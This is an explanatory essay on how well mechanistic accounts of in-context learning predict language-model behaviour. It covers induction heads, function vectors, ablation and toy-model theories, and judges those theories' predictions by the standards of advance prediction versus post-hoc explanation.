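# Predicting in-context learning from circuits: the track record

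## Induction heads, function vectors and what counts as a prediction

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the tokens before it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern how it turns text into predictions. In-context learning happens when the model gets better at a task, or at predicting a text, by using material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model continues with "Yellow". Two solved examples are enough to establish that the task is to name a colour, although the prompt contains no instruction and does not include the word "Yellow".

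Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, have traced part of in-context learning to identifiable components. They use the term "circuit" for a group of components that carry out a computation together. Most of the work on in-context learning concerns induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, and function-vector heads, which carry an encoding of the task. If these descriptions are correct, someone who knows the circuit should be able to predict how a model will behave in a case nobody has tried. Whether researchers have done this is a separate question from whether the circuits exist, and the answer depends on what they measure and what counts as a prediction.

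### Two measures of in-context learning

Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers when the prompt contains a few solved examples of the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) measured it using prompts with ten input-output pairs followed by one input whose output the model had to supply, and averaged the results over 19 language tasks.

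The other measure, token-loss difference, does without tasks. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Tokens late in a text are on average easier to predict than tokens near its start, because there is more to go on. The measure captures this gain with a subtraction, averaged over many texts:

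token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

A higher value means more gain from context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) introduced the measure in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, with the opposite sign, and called it the in-context learning score. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign and proposed the present name so that readers would not confuse it with few-shot performance. Olsson and colleagues admit that the two token positions are somewhat arbitrary. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify the language and type of document, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token texts they used. Other positions did not change their conclusions.

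In the fully trained models with two or more layers, the loss was about 0.4 nats lower at position 500 than at position 50 (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, these models gave the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Oddly, the difference in loss was almost the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters (essentially, weights). The larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens, so subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at the other removes it.

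A measure that gives a tiny model and a large one the same score is a poor proxy for the ability to do new tasks from examples. We therefore have no good reason to expect it to change in step with a measure of that ability, and Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling the same heads can affect the two measures quite differently. Recent work such as *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) still reports them separately. A forecast about either measure therefore needs to be tested on that same measure.

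### Attention heads and the residual stream

Both kinds of head are parts of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer maintains a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds the result of its own computation. What one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless some component cancels it, so the stream can carry information between components many layers apart.

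Layers of one type, known as MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron), process each position separately. Attention layers move information from one position to another, and each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. An attention head does its work in two separable parts. It computes a query from the stream at the current position and a key from the stream at each available position up to that point; the better a key matches the query, the more weight the head puts on that position. It then copies information from the positions in proportion to those weights. For the current position *i* the output is

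output at *i* = W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

where x_j is the stream at position *j*, A_ij is the attention weight and W_V and W_O are fixed matrices that determine what the head extracts and how it writes the result. Queries and keys enter only through A. Because of this split, researchers can study where a head attends apart from what it copies, and alter the one while holding the other still.

### The induction circuit, step by step

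Elhage and colleagues use the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel as an illustration. It contains the words "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs". If each word is a single token, a model that has reached the second "Mrs" must predict the token that follows.

The circuit consists of two heads in different layers. The one in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, which attends from every position to the one immediately before it and copies that token's identity forward. At "Dursley", it writes into the stream that the previous token was "Mrs". The stream at "Dursley" then holds both the word itself and its predecessor, stored in different directions of the vector so that they don't interfere with each other.

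The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second "Mrs", its query encodes "Mrs". Its keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote to the stream, so each key encodes the token *before* its position. The query therefore matches the key at "Dursley" rather than the one at the first "Mrs". The head attends to "Dursley" and copies its identity to the current position, which raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. In general, the circuit completes a sequence A B ... A with B. Elhage and colleagues describe the one-place shift in the keys as the central trick.

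It follows from the wiring alone that a standard transformer with one layer cannot form an induction head, because the streams in a first layer contain no information about neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues later used this fact to build a modified architecture in which one layer is enough. The rule also doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it should hold for sequences quite unlike anything in the training data. After forming their account on ordinary text, Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving a two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The heads attended to the positions that the account required. This is a modest result in a very small model, but the test could easily have failed.

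Induction heads can also make some predictions worse. They form during the phase change, a short stretch early in training in which the token-loss difference jumps. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions from before and after that stretch on the same Harry Potter paragraph. The later version did worse on the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". They present this as an anecdote, and one token in one paragraph can't support much more than that.

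In a two-layer model without MLP layers, researchers can read the circuit off the weights. In larger models, where they mostly cannot, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, and its output raises that token's probability. Yin and Steinhardt score heads on attention alone. They repeat a string of 50 random tokens, measure how much of a head's attention falls on the position an induction head would attend to, and count the top 2 per cent of heads in each model as its induction heads. This score does not show what mechanism produces the attention. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, use a different mechanism that relies on the encoding of positions, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes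 that the mechanism grows more complex in larger models even though the principle still holds. In a large model, "induction head" therefore refers to a behaviour, and the two-head circuit is its presumed cause.

### Function vectors and ablation

Literal induction cannot correctly complete "Corn →". A head that copies what followed an earlier arrow could output "Red" or "Green", but both are wrong, so something in the model has to represent the task.

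Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry this representation. For a task such as producing antonyms, they recorded each head's average output over prompts with correct examples. They then ran the model on prompts whose answers had been shuffled among the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed the task. During these runs they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. If the probability of the right answer rose, that head was evidently carrying task information. They repeated this for every head over many tasks and kept the ten with the largest average effect, out of 448 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. These ten are the function-vector heads, and the sum of their average outputs on a task is the function vector for that task. When they added the antonym vector to the residual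 stream of a prompt containing a new word and no examples, the model often produced the word's opposite.

Hendel and colleagues arrived at a closely related construction, the task vector, in the same year. They copied the whole residual stream at the final arrow of a few-shot prompt, at an intermediate layer, and used it to overwrite the stream at the corresponding place in a run with only a new query. They say they do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. Much the same is true of function vectors. Researchers know which heads carry the information and what happens when they move it, but they have no step-by-step account like the one for "Mrs Dursley", which limits the predictions anyone can derive.

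Evidence that a component matters usually comes from ablation, which means disabling the component and observing what changes. Olsson and colleagues set a head's contribution to the residual stream to zero. Yin and Steinhardt prefer to replace the head's output with its average over a dataset. Later layers may never receive a zero from that head in normal operation, in which case part of the damage comes from the unusual input and not from the missing function. A third variant substitutes the output of another head picked at random.

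Ablation results can also mislead in less obvious ways. Olsson and colleagues found that in small models, removing most heads other than induction heads increased measured in-context learning. They attribute this to the removal damaging ordinary prediction, which left more for context to contribute. A drop or rise after ablation therefore means little without a comparison, normally the effect of removing the same number of random heads.

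### The 2022 hypothesis

Induction heads became prominent because Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Their claim was about in-context learning as measured by token-loss difference.

Literal copying could hardly explain so much, so the hypothesis includes a looser version in which a head matches a token *similar* to the current one and promotes something similar to what followed it. The researchers found examples in a 13-billion-parameter model. One head that met the strict definition on random tokens also helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the other language that corresponded to the next word. Another worked on lines of two words and a label, where the categories of the words determined the label. At "January bird" it attended mainly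 to the line "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, and much less to "grey bird". Across a range of such problems, about 65 per cent of its attention went to the correct positions.

They studied 34 models and graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small models, attention layers only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads supply some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
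| Induction heads supply most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Causal" refers mostly to ablations. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports more than 50,000 of them, all on models of at most six layers. It reports none for the full-scale models, because the compute needed for a complete set grows faster than model size. The evidence for those models is mainly timing. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in the same early window of training in which the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats.

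Other combinations of heads that work together across layers could account for more of the improvement than induction heads do, and Olsson and colleagues themselves raise this most serious alternative. Large models could contain many such combinations, and if they also form during the phase change, every curve would look the same. The timing is also stronger evidence about the phase change than about the finished model, since heads can change roles later without changing the score. "Medium" seems a little generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues do call the evidence preliminary and indirect, but that qualification is easily lost when others repeat the hypothesis.

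### Advance predictions and post-hoc explanations

An advance prediction is a falsifiable claim about what will be observed, derived from a mechanism before anyone makes the observation. A post-hoc explanation is devised by someone who already knows the result. Someone who has seen two curves rise together can nearly always find a story that connects them, but it is harder to predict that they will rise together.

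Philosophers of science have long argued about whether it matters if a theory comes before or after the evidence for it. Douglas and Magnus begin *State of the field* with three scientists. One predicts a new result from her theory and then confirms it. Another collects the evidence first and adjusts her theory to fit. The third also adjusts her theory to fit the evidence, but she hides this and presents the result as a prediction. Most people feel that the third has claimed more support than she has, which makes sense only if prediction counts for more than fitting.

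*Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) recounts a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that illustrates one reason why predicting results can count for more than explaining them afterwards. A man watches 99 coin tosses, recites the outcomes, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. A woman writes down all hundred outcomes before the first toss, with heads as the last, and her first 99 prove correct. Both now have the same theory and the same evidence for it, but her prediction for the hundredth toss is far more credible than his. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10^29, so she very probably has a reliable method, while his recital is no evidence that he has one.

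A theory fitted to known facts may also fit their noise, or include awkward additions that nobody would have proposed otherwise. The risk grows when researchers search through many possible relationships. The encyclopedia describes a study that compared a large number of infant experiences, from nursing to toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some correlations were likely to turn up by chance. Interpretability researchers have similar freedom. The largest GPT-2 model has 1,200 attention heads, and a researcher can also choose among methods of ablation, cut-offs for what counts as an induction head, and two measures of in-context learning. Making these choices after seeing the results can produce a pattern where there is none. Karl Popper's demand for "risky predictions", ones that would probably fail if the theory were false, guards against this.

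Not everyone agrees that successful predictions deserve special weight. John Stuart Mill thought they impressed mainly the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary" and argued that what counts is the independent reason for a hypothesis, which people who predict in advance usually have. Fitting a claim to known data can also be harmless. A class average, for example, is calculated from the students' scores and is still right. Most defenders of prediction now concede that known results give some support, though less than predicted ones. Many would also credit a theory with an old fact that played no part in its construction. That is reasonable, but as Douglas and Magnus observe, it is much easier to establish when a result became known than what a scientist had in mind while building a theory, so dates are the more practical test for judging a track record.

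Interpretability researchers accept that explanations should make testable predictions. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on the field's standards, includes a definition that requires this of any valid mechanistic explanation. Researchers agree less on what the explanations should predict. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, point out that researchers often predict the effect of an intervention inside the network but rarely predict the network's output on new inputs.

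They tried the latter on 270 small models trained to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well, one that counts brackets and one that checks whether they nest properly. They could usually tell from attention patterns on that data alone which models would apply the nesting rule to strings where the two rules disagree. But ablation showed that some of the heads whose patterns predicted a rule worked against that rule. A successful forecast is useful, but it does not confirm a circuit, because it can rely on an internal pattern that plays no part in producing the behaviour.

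Four questions put these considerations into a form that fits individual experiments:

1. Did the researchers state the prediction before they knew the result?
2. Did it follow from the mechanism, or would someone ignorant of the circuit have expected the same thing?
3. Did it give only a direction, or a magnitude as well?
4. On what size of model did they test it?

Papers normally present prediction and result together, so readers often have to infer which came first. They can do this most safely when the experiment would make no sense without the prediction, as when researchers build a new architecture to find out what a circuit needs. A stated magnitude matters because it makes a claim easier to disprove. Almost any drop in performance is compatible with the claim that "these heads contribute". Model size matters because much of the cleanest work uses toy models, which are small networks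 trained on artificial tasks so that researchers can fully analyse how they work.

Suppose a researcher uses repeated random tokens to identify two induction heads in a model with 160 million parameters and 144 heads. Before doing anything else, she writes down a forecast for a text in which an invented surname follows "Mrs" once and "Mrs" appears again later. She predicts that zeroing the two heads will cut the probability of the surname after the second "Mrs" by at least half, and that zeroing two other heads from the same layers will cut it by less than a tenth. When she runs the test, zeroing the induction heads cuts the probability by 60 per cent and zeroing the other two cuts it by 4 per cent.

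She made her prediction beforehand, and the contrast between the two pairs of heads does come from the circuit, since a person who knew only that language models tend to repeat names could not have said which heads to remove. Her figure of one half was an informed guess, because the account of matching and copying doesn't determine it, so only the direction of the effect counts as a prediction from the mechanism. The result also doesn't show what would happen in a model a thousand times larger, where other heads might perform the same function.

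Now suppose that she had first zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn, picked the two whose removal did the most damage, and only then noticed that they attend like induction heads. Her measurements could be identical. But some pair of heads had to rank highest, and if that pair had shown a different attention pattern, she would have written a different explanation.

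## Theory and small models trained on artificial tasks

In a toy model, researchers can sometimes predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. The network may have only one or two layers, and the researchers choose the task, so they know the best possible answer and can write the mechanism as an equation and calculate a number from it. They can also train the same network hundreds of times, which nobody can afford to do with a large language model. The most exact predictions about in-context learning come from this kind of work, though some hold only for one task or one training method.

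### How a network learns the induction circuit

Olsson and colleagues showed that induction heads form abruptly but did not establish why. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, looked for the reason in a classification task. Each prompt contains eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item whose label the network must supply. The items are noisy versions of class prototypes, and at least one of the eight belongs to the target's class. The network can memorise which label goes with each class, or it can find the matching item in the prompt and copy the label that follows it. Reddy separated these abilities by testing the network on new classes, whose labels it could not have memorised.

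There were 32 labels in all, so a random guess was right one time in 32. The accuracy of a network with two attention layers and a small classifier on top first rose slowly towards one in eight, because the network had learned to pick at random among the labels in the prompt. Its accuracy then jumped to nearly 100 per cent. At the same time, tokens in the first layer began to attend to their predecessors and the target began to attend to the correct label, as the induction circuit requires.

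Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a version with only two adjustable numbers. One sets how strongly each token attends to its predecessor, and the other sets how strongly the target attends to a label whose preceding item matches it. This reduced network responded to changes in the training data in the same ways as the full one. That is good evidence for the mechanism but not a prediction, since Reddy already had the full network's results.

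The prediction came from a further simplification, an equation for the loss in terms of the two attention strengths and the strength of the classifier. Each of the three helps only if the others are in place, so the loss barely changes near the start of training. Only the classifier has a slope to follow there, of size

slope = (L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

where L is the number of labels in the task and N the number in the prompt. With L = 32 and N = 8 the slope is 24/544, or about 0.044. This is enough for the classifier to make slow progress, which eventually makes it worthwhile to strengthen attention, and the loss then falls steeply. If L equals N, the slope is zero. Every label is in every prompt, so a network gains nothing by restricting its guesses to labels it can see. According to the equation, training can then go either to the induction circuit or to a much poorer solution.

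Reddy had already seen that only two of six training runs of the reduced network with L = N = 8 learned the task in context, so the equation explains that result post hoc. Reddy then tested the equation on the full network, which learned reliably when L exceeded N and unreliably when they were equal. The equation predicts only the direction of this effect, but the direction is surprising because one would expect a task with fewer labels to choose from to be easier.

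In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the one before it. Every sequence came from a new random chain with two or three possible tokens, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which is best done by counting. Suppose the possible tokens are A and B, A has occurred four times before, and B followed it on three of those occasions. The best estimate of the probability that B comes next after A is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds. An induction head can come close to this estimate if it attends to every earlier occurrence of the current token and averages the tokens that followed.

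Two-layer transformers reached this solution in stages. They first gave all tokens the same probability, then predicted from how often each token had occurred, and after a long plateau switched abruptly to counting pairs. One-layer transformers never made the switch. To find out why, Edelman and colleagues calculated the first two steps of training in a simplified model. The first step begins to set up the matching in the second layer. The first layer doesn't start to favour the useful distance, one token back, until the second step.

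The calculation also implied that the first layer should come to favour looking back three or five tokens over two or four, although none of these distances is useful. A chain with two tokens shows roughly why. A token's influence on later ones shrinks by a factor λ at each step, and λ is negative in chains that tend to alternate. The training signal for looking back *d* tokens to predict the next one is roughly proportional to λ^(d+1). Averaged over random chains, λ² is 1/6 and λ⁴ is 1/15, but λ³ is zero because the positive and negative values cancel. Distances of one and three therefore get a signal, while a distance of two gets almost none.

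The transformers did develop this pattern, shortly before they switched to counting pairs. The agreement is qualitative, not quantitative. Still, nobody would have expected the pattern merely from knowing that induction heads copy, so the prediction was about as risky as a qualitative one can be.

The same experiments show that lessons from one toy task can transfer poorly to another. In Reddy's task, training needs the crude strategy of guessing among the visible labels in order to progress, whereas the crude strategy of counting single tokens appears to hinder learning in the Markov task. When Edelman and colleagues changed the data so that single-token counts carried no information, the transformers learned much faster, with almost no plateau.

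Both studies use simplified equations to reason about what causes the jump. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened in training with a method called clamping, which supplies part of a finished circuit from the first training step and lets the network learn the rest. They started from an equation in which a network has to learn three quantities that matter only through their product. The error stays flat for a while and then drops suddenly, but if two of the quantities already have their final values, it falls smoothly from the start. So if interacting parts cause the jump, supplying all but one of them should remove it.

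They tested this with a two-layer transformer that saw two handwritten characters with labels and then had to label a third. Without clamping, the sudden drop in loss took about 200,000 iterations. When they supplied the output of the previous-token heads, it took about 75,000. When they supplied the whole matching operation, so that the network only had to learn to copy a label to the output, the loss fell smoothly. They concluded that copying the previous token forward, matching, and copying the label to the output have to develop together. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that copying the label was easy.

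The general expectation came before the experiment, but Singh and colleagues arrived at the division into three parts by trying one clamp after another. The division proved useful afterwards. More character classes slowed the learning of matching without affecting copying, and more labels slowed copying without affecting matching. Since each part learns much faster alone than the whole circuit does, Singh and colleagues suggest that researchers might use the parts to forecast the effect of new training data without waiting for a full run. They did not make such a forecast, and the formula that other researchers have fitted to the timing in language models does not use these parts.

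Their ablations also show that a head's strength can be a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. The strongest induction head could do the task alone with 98 per cent accuracy, yet removing it lowered the full network's accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker heads together could replace it.

### Predictions with numbers in them

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, obtained the closest numerical agreement. Their task resembles Reddy's, with a fixed set of K item-label pairs for training and N pairs in each prompt. A one-layer transformer with N = 100 memorised the pairs when K was well below about 10,000 and learned in context when K was well above it. Nguyen and Reddy proposed that at large K the network runs out of time to memorise the pairs, rather than capacity.

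In their account the MLP memorises, the attention head looks up the answer in the prompt, and the network adds the two results. Whichever part learns first removes most of the loss, which leaves the other with little to learn from. From the equations for the attention head they derived the time it needs:

time to learn in context ≈ N √(2π) e^(−β₀)

where β₀ is the strength of matching at the start of training. They had no theory for the time an MLP needs to memorise K pairs, so they measured it in separate experiments and found that it grew as K^0.7. The switch comes where the two times are equal, which makes the critical number of pairs proportional to N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. In the full transformer they measured an exponent of 1.41. Put another way, doubling the length of the prompt should multiply the critical number of pairs by 2.69, and the measured exponent gives 2.66.

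Although the calculation contains a measured quantity, that measurement came from networks without attention, so Nguyen and Reddy did not fit it to the result they wanted to predict. They tested six predictions in all:

| Derived from the reduced model | Found in the transformer |
|---|---|
| Critical number of pairs grows as N^1.43 | Exponent of 1.41 |
| Typical time to learn in context is proportional to N | Linear, with about 100 runs for each N |
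| Some runs take far longer than the typical time | Confirmed in the same runs |
| Near the critical number, a run learns fairly soon or never | Confirmed in about 250 runs |
| Once in-context learning has appeared, its loss and the loss from memory follow a fixed relation | Close match |
| Learning often fails if each prompt contains equal numbers of both labels | Far fewer runs succeeded |

The split between runs that learn and runs that never do is a weaker test of the theory than the failure with balanced labels, because the split was visible in the transformer before it was derived, and earlier work had reported it too. In ordinary prompts, the more common label is slightly more likely to be correct, and this small bias pushes the attention head in a useful direction. Balancing the labels removes the push, much as setting L equal to N does in Reddy's task.

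In April 2026 Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, applied similar reasoning to the two-layer induction circuit. They went back to Markov chains, now with ten possible tokens, and reduced the circuit's early growth to two quantities. Here β is the strength of matching and δ the strength of attention to the previous token:

growth rate of β ≈ I H_N / 3N

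growth rate of δ ≈ F / 3N

N is now the length of the sequence, I and F are positive constants that depend on the chains, and H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, which grows like log N. F arises because the next token is slightly more likely than chance to repeat the one before last, so training weakly favors looking back one token well before an induction head becomes useful.

Gibson and colleagues saw that redrawing the second-to-last token of each sequence at random would remove this push. Attention to the previous token should then grow only because matching has started to help. Since matching grows in proportion to the time *t*, δ should grow as t² instead of t. δ did grow as t², while β still grew as t. This is a strong test because both the intervention and the form of the result came from the theory.

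Their other prediction was that the time before an induction head forms should be proportional to N/log N, where N is the sequence length. An induction head should therefore take about 3.2 times as long to form with sequences of 1,024 tokens as with sequences of 256, compared with 4 times as long if the time were proportional to N. The rule held in their simplified transformer and in a more standard one that lacked the first MLP layer and was trained to predict only the final token. For ordinary training, in which the model predicts every token, the theory gives 2N/(log N)².

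These rules hold for a basic optimiser and one way of encoding positions. Developers of language models use more sophisticated choices, and Gibson and colleagues report that these introduce effects the theory leaves out. The rule also differs from the one Nguyen and Reddy confirmed, in which the time is proportional to N. Each rule is right for its own task, so a forecaster would have to derive another one for a new task.

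### When in-context learning fades

In some toy settings, in-context learning appears and later vanishes, even though training continues on the same data. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced this by penalising large weights more heavily in the attention head than in the MLP. The MLP continues to memorise very slowly after the head has learned to solve the task in context. Once the MLP has memorised enough, the head reduces the loss by less than the penalty on its weights, so training shrinks those weights and in-context learning disappears.

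This explanation treats the two parts as independent. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the parts were not independent in their network. They again used handwritten characters, but each of 12,800 classes now kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels. To test whether it relied on the prompt or on memory, they swapped the two labels in a prompt. Early in training the network gave the label paired with the character in the prompt, but by the end it gave the label it had memorised.

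The network's final strategy was a hybrid that used memory to choose among the labels in the prompt. It had not simply memorised the answers, since it did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt. Singh and colleagues found that this strategy and in-context learning use the same heads in the second layer. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, in-context learning rose and fell almost exactly as before. The change was in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. Someone who had tracked only the formation of the second-layer heads would have wrongly predicted that in-context learning would last.

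The sharing also explains why in-context learning appears at all, even though the hybrid strategy later replaces it. As the hybrid strategy slowly develops, it helps build the second layer, which in-context learning can use immediately. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition" and wrote a minimal mathematical model of it. The model suggested that in-context learning would survive if the hybrid lost its long-run advantage. In the original task, the character in the prompt and the query were different drawings from the same class. When they used the same drawing for both, in-context learning emerged and persisted.

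They say they used the model to find this setting, so the result counts as an advance prediction. The model predicted only the direction of the effect, not how long the ability should last, and no finite training run can show that it would last for ever. The prediction is still more useful than another explanation of the original curve, because it showed them what to change.

Gibson and colleagues found that memorisation and in-context learning can compete in two ways, depending on how many Markov chains the training data contains. With fewer than about 94 chains, their network memorised them before an induction head could form. With more than that, the induction head formed first, but memorisation eventually replaced it. Above roughly 7,000 chains, the induction head seemed to last indefinitely, because the network could no longer store and retrieve all the chains. The 7,000 figure was extrapolated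 from a fitted curve, and a different measurement suggested 5,000.

They tested the explanation for the lower threshold. If the outcome depends on a race between the induction circuit and memorisation, slowing the circuit or speeding up memorisation should raise the threshold. Slowing the circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain raised it tenfold. The theory predicted the direction of both changes but not their size.

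Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuit that the network uses once it has memorised the chains, and found no induction head in it. The first layer encodes pairs of neighbouring tokens, the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and a final MLP uses the average to retrieve the right probabilities. The average acts as a task vector. When they moved it from a sequence generated by one chain to a sequence generated by another, the network's predictions followed the chain the vector came from.

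This circuit can also handle chains it has never seen if the vector is large enough and the training data includes enough different chains. When Gibson and colleagues prevented the second layer from matching tokens, a wide enough transformer still went through the same stages of memorising and generalising. Correct answers on new sequences therefore do not prove that an induction head produced them, even in a two-layer network trained only on Markov chains.

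### Predicting behaviour without looking inside

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted the outputs of small transformers throughout training without using their circuits or weights. They trained the transformers on three kinds of task: estimating the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far, linear regression, and classifying items. For each kind, they sampled a limited number of tasks from a much broader distribution and generated the training data from those.

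They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor knows the list of training tasks and works out which of them the prompt comes from. The generalising predictor assumes that the task could be any from the broader distribution. In the urn task, for example, it more or less counts the balls. Their forecast for the network is a weighted average:

forecast = p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × generalising prediction

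log(p / (1 − p)) = γ T^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

T is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training data. ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated from how far its code and data could be compressed. A third constant, β, determines how quickly the penalty grows with complexity. At first the penalty dominates and the network generalises. The evidence for memorising grows with T and eventually outweighs the penalty.

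They fitted the constants α, β and γ to checkpoints from 11 training runs, then predicted the remaining conditions as well. Across many variations in network width, prompt length and task size, the forecasts explained 97 per cent of the variance in the regression outputs. Their agreement rate with the network was 0.92 in classification, and their rank correlation with it was 0.97 in the urn task. No circuit-based forecast in this literature covers as much behaviour with as few constants.

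The formula also gives the time at which memorising takes over, by setting p to one half:

T* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would multiply the time by four. The formula therefore implies that the time to lose in-context learning grows faster than linearly with the number of training tasks. The measured time did, although the last two points drifted away from the predicted curve. The agreement is somewhat less impressive because Wurgaft and colleagues chose a learning-rate schedule for this experiment that they had found brought the network closer to their theory.

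This method may make circuits unnecessary for forecasting the outputs of these networks on familiar kinds of prompt. But it requires someone to write down the competing strategies beforehand, and nobody can do that for ordinary text. The analysis also covers only sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues name extending it to other sequences as a next step. It doesn't predict what will happen if someone removes a head or redraws the second-to-last token, which the circuit theories predicted well.

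### In-context learning as gradient descent

Another line of theory starts from an algebraic link between attention and gradient descent, the usual method of training a network. Each step of gradient descent calculates how the error depends on the weights, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer can make the same prediction as a linear model after one such step on the examples in the prompt. This linear model is implied, and its weights exist only during the calculation.

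Suppose the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a query x_q. A linear model predicts w·x, and its error on the examples is ½ Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)². If w starts at zero, the gradient of the error is −Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step with learning rate η therefore gives

w₁ = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ

and the prediction for the query is

w₁·x_q = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

A linear attention head with query x_q, keys xᵢ and values yᵢ can compute the same expression. Linear attention leaves out the usual step that turns the query-key dot products into positive weights adding up to one, so the weight on each yᵢ is just xᵢ·x_q. The head sums the weighted values and multiplies by a constant η, which again gives η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q).

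Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and the query is 3. With η = 0.2, gradient descent gives w₁ = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6, which is correct. The attention head computes weights of 3 and 6 and multiplies them by the values 2 and 4 to get 6 + 24 = 30. It then scales this by 0.2 and also predicts 6.

The step gave the right answer because a learning rate of 0.2 happens to suit these inputs. If every input and output is twice as large, the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8), the query is 6 and the right answer is 12. The same head now gives 0.2 × (4 × 12 + 8 × 24) = 48, because its learning rate is fixed in its weights and cannot adjust to the larger inputs.

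When each input has two numbers, one step can go wrong in another way. If the true weights are (3, −1), the input (1, 1) has output 2 and the input (1, 0) has output 3. These two examples fully determine the answer for the query (0, 1), which is −1. The head gives the examples weights of 1 and 0, so it predicts 2η, which has the wrong sign for any positive learning rate η.

A layer that can compute this won't necessarily learn to do so. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for one layer of linear attention trained on random linear regression problems, the weights with the lowest possible training loss implement exactly one step of gradient descent, with some learning rate. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained weights matched their construction, after allowing for equivalent ways of writing the same calculation. In this setting,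 the theory therefore predicts the trained network almost completely.

### Gradient descent outside its home setting

Even on regression, gradient descent from zero does not describe every trained transformer. When Wurgaft and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on a small number of regression tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising predictor, which has the possible answers built in. Gradient descent from zero lacks that information because it uses only the examples in the prompt. The gradient descent account can therefore apply at most to networks trained on enough different tasks, and to some of those only until they begin to behave like the memorising predictor.

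In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained transformers on regression problems and tested them on prompts from a shifted distribution, and the transformers did badly. Least squares would still have worked, since it finds the best-fitting weights for any set of examples. Hill and colleagues concluded that the transformers had not learned an algorithm of that kind.

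Defenders of the gradient-descent account can fairly reply that one step with a fixed learning rate also fails when the inputs change, as the example with doubled numbers shows, so the result counts more against least squares than against a single step. But this reply requires a specific error. In one layer of linear attention, doubling all the inputs and outputs makes the predictions four times the correct size, and an error of any other size would refute the account. Defenders can also allow training to set a separate step size for each direction of the input. This would fix the example with the wrong sign, but it would also leave more to be fitted and so make the theory harder to refute.

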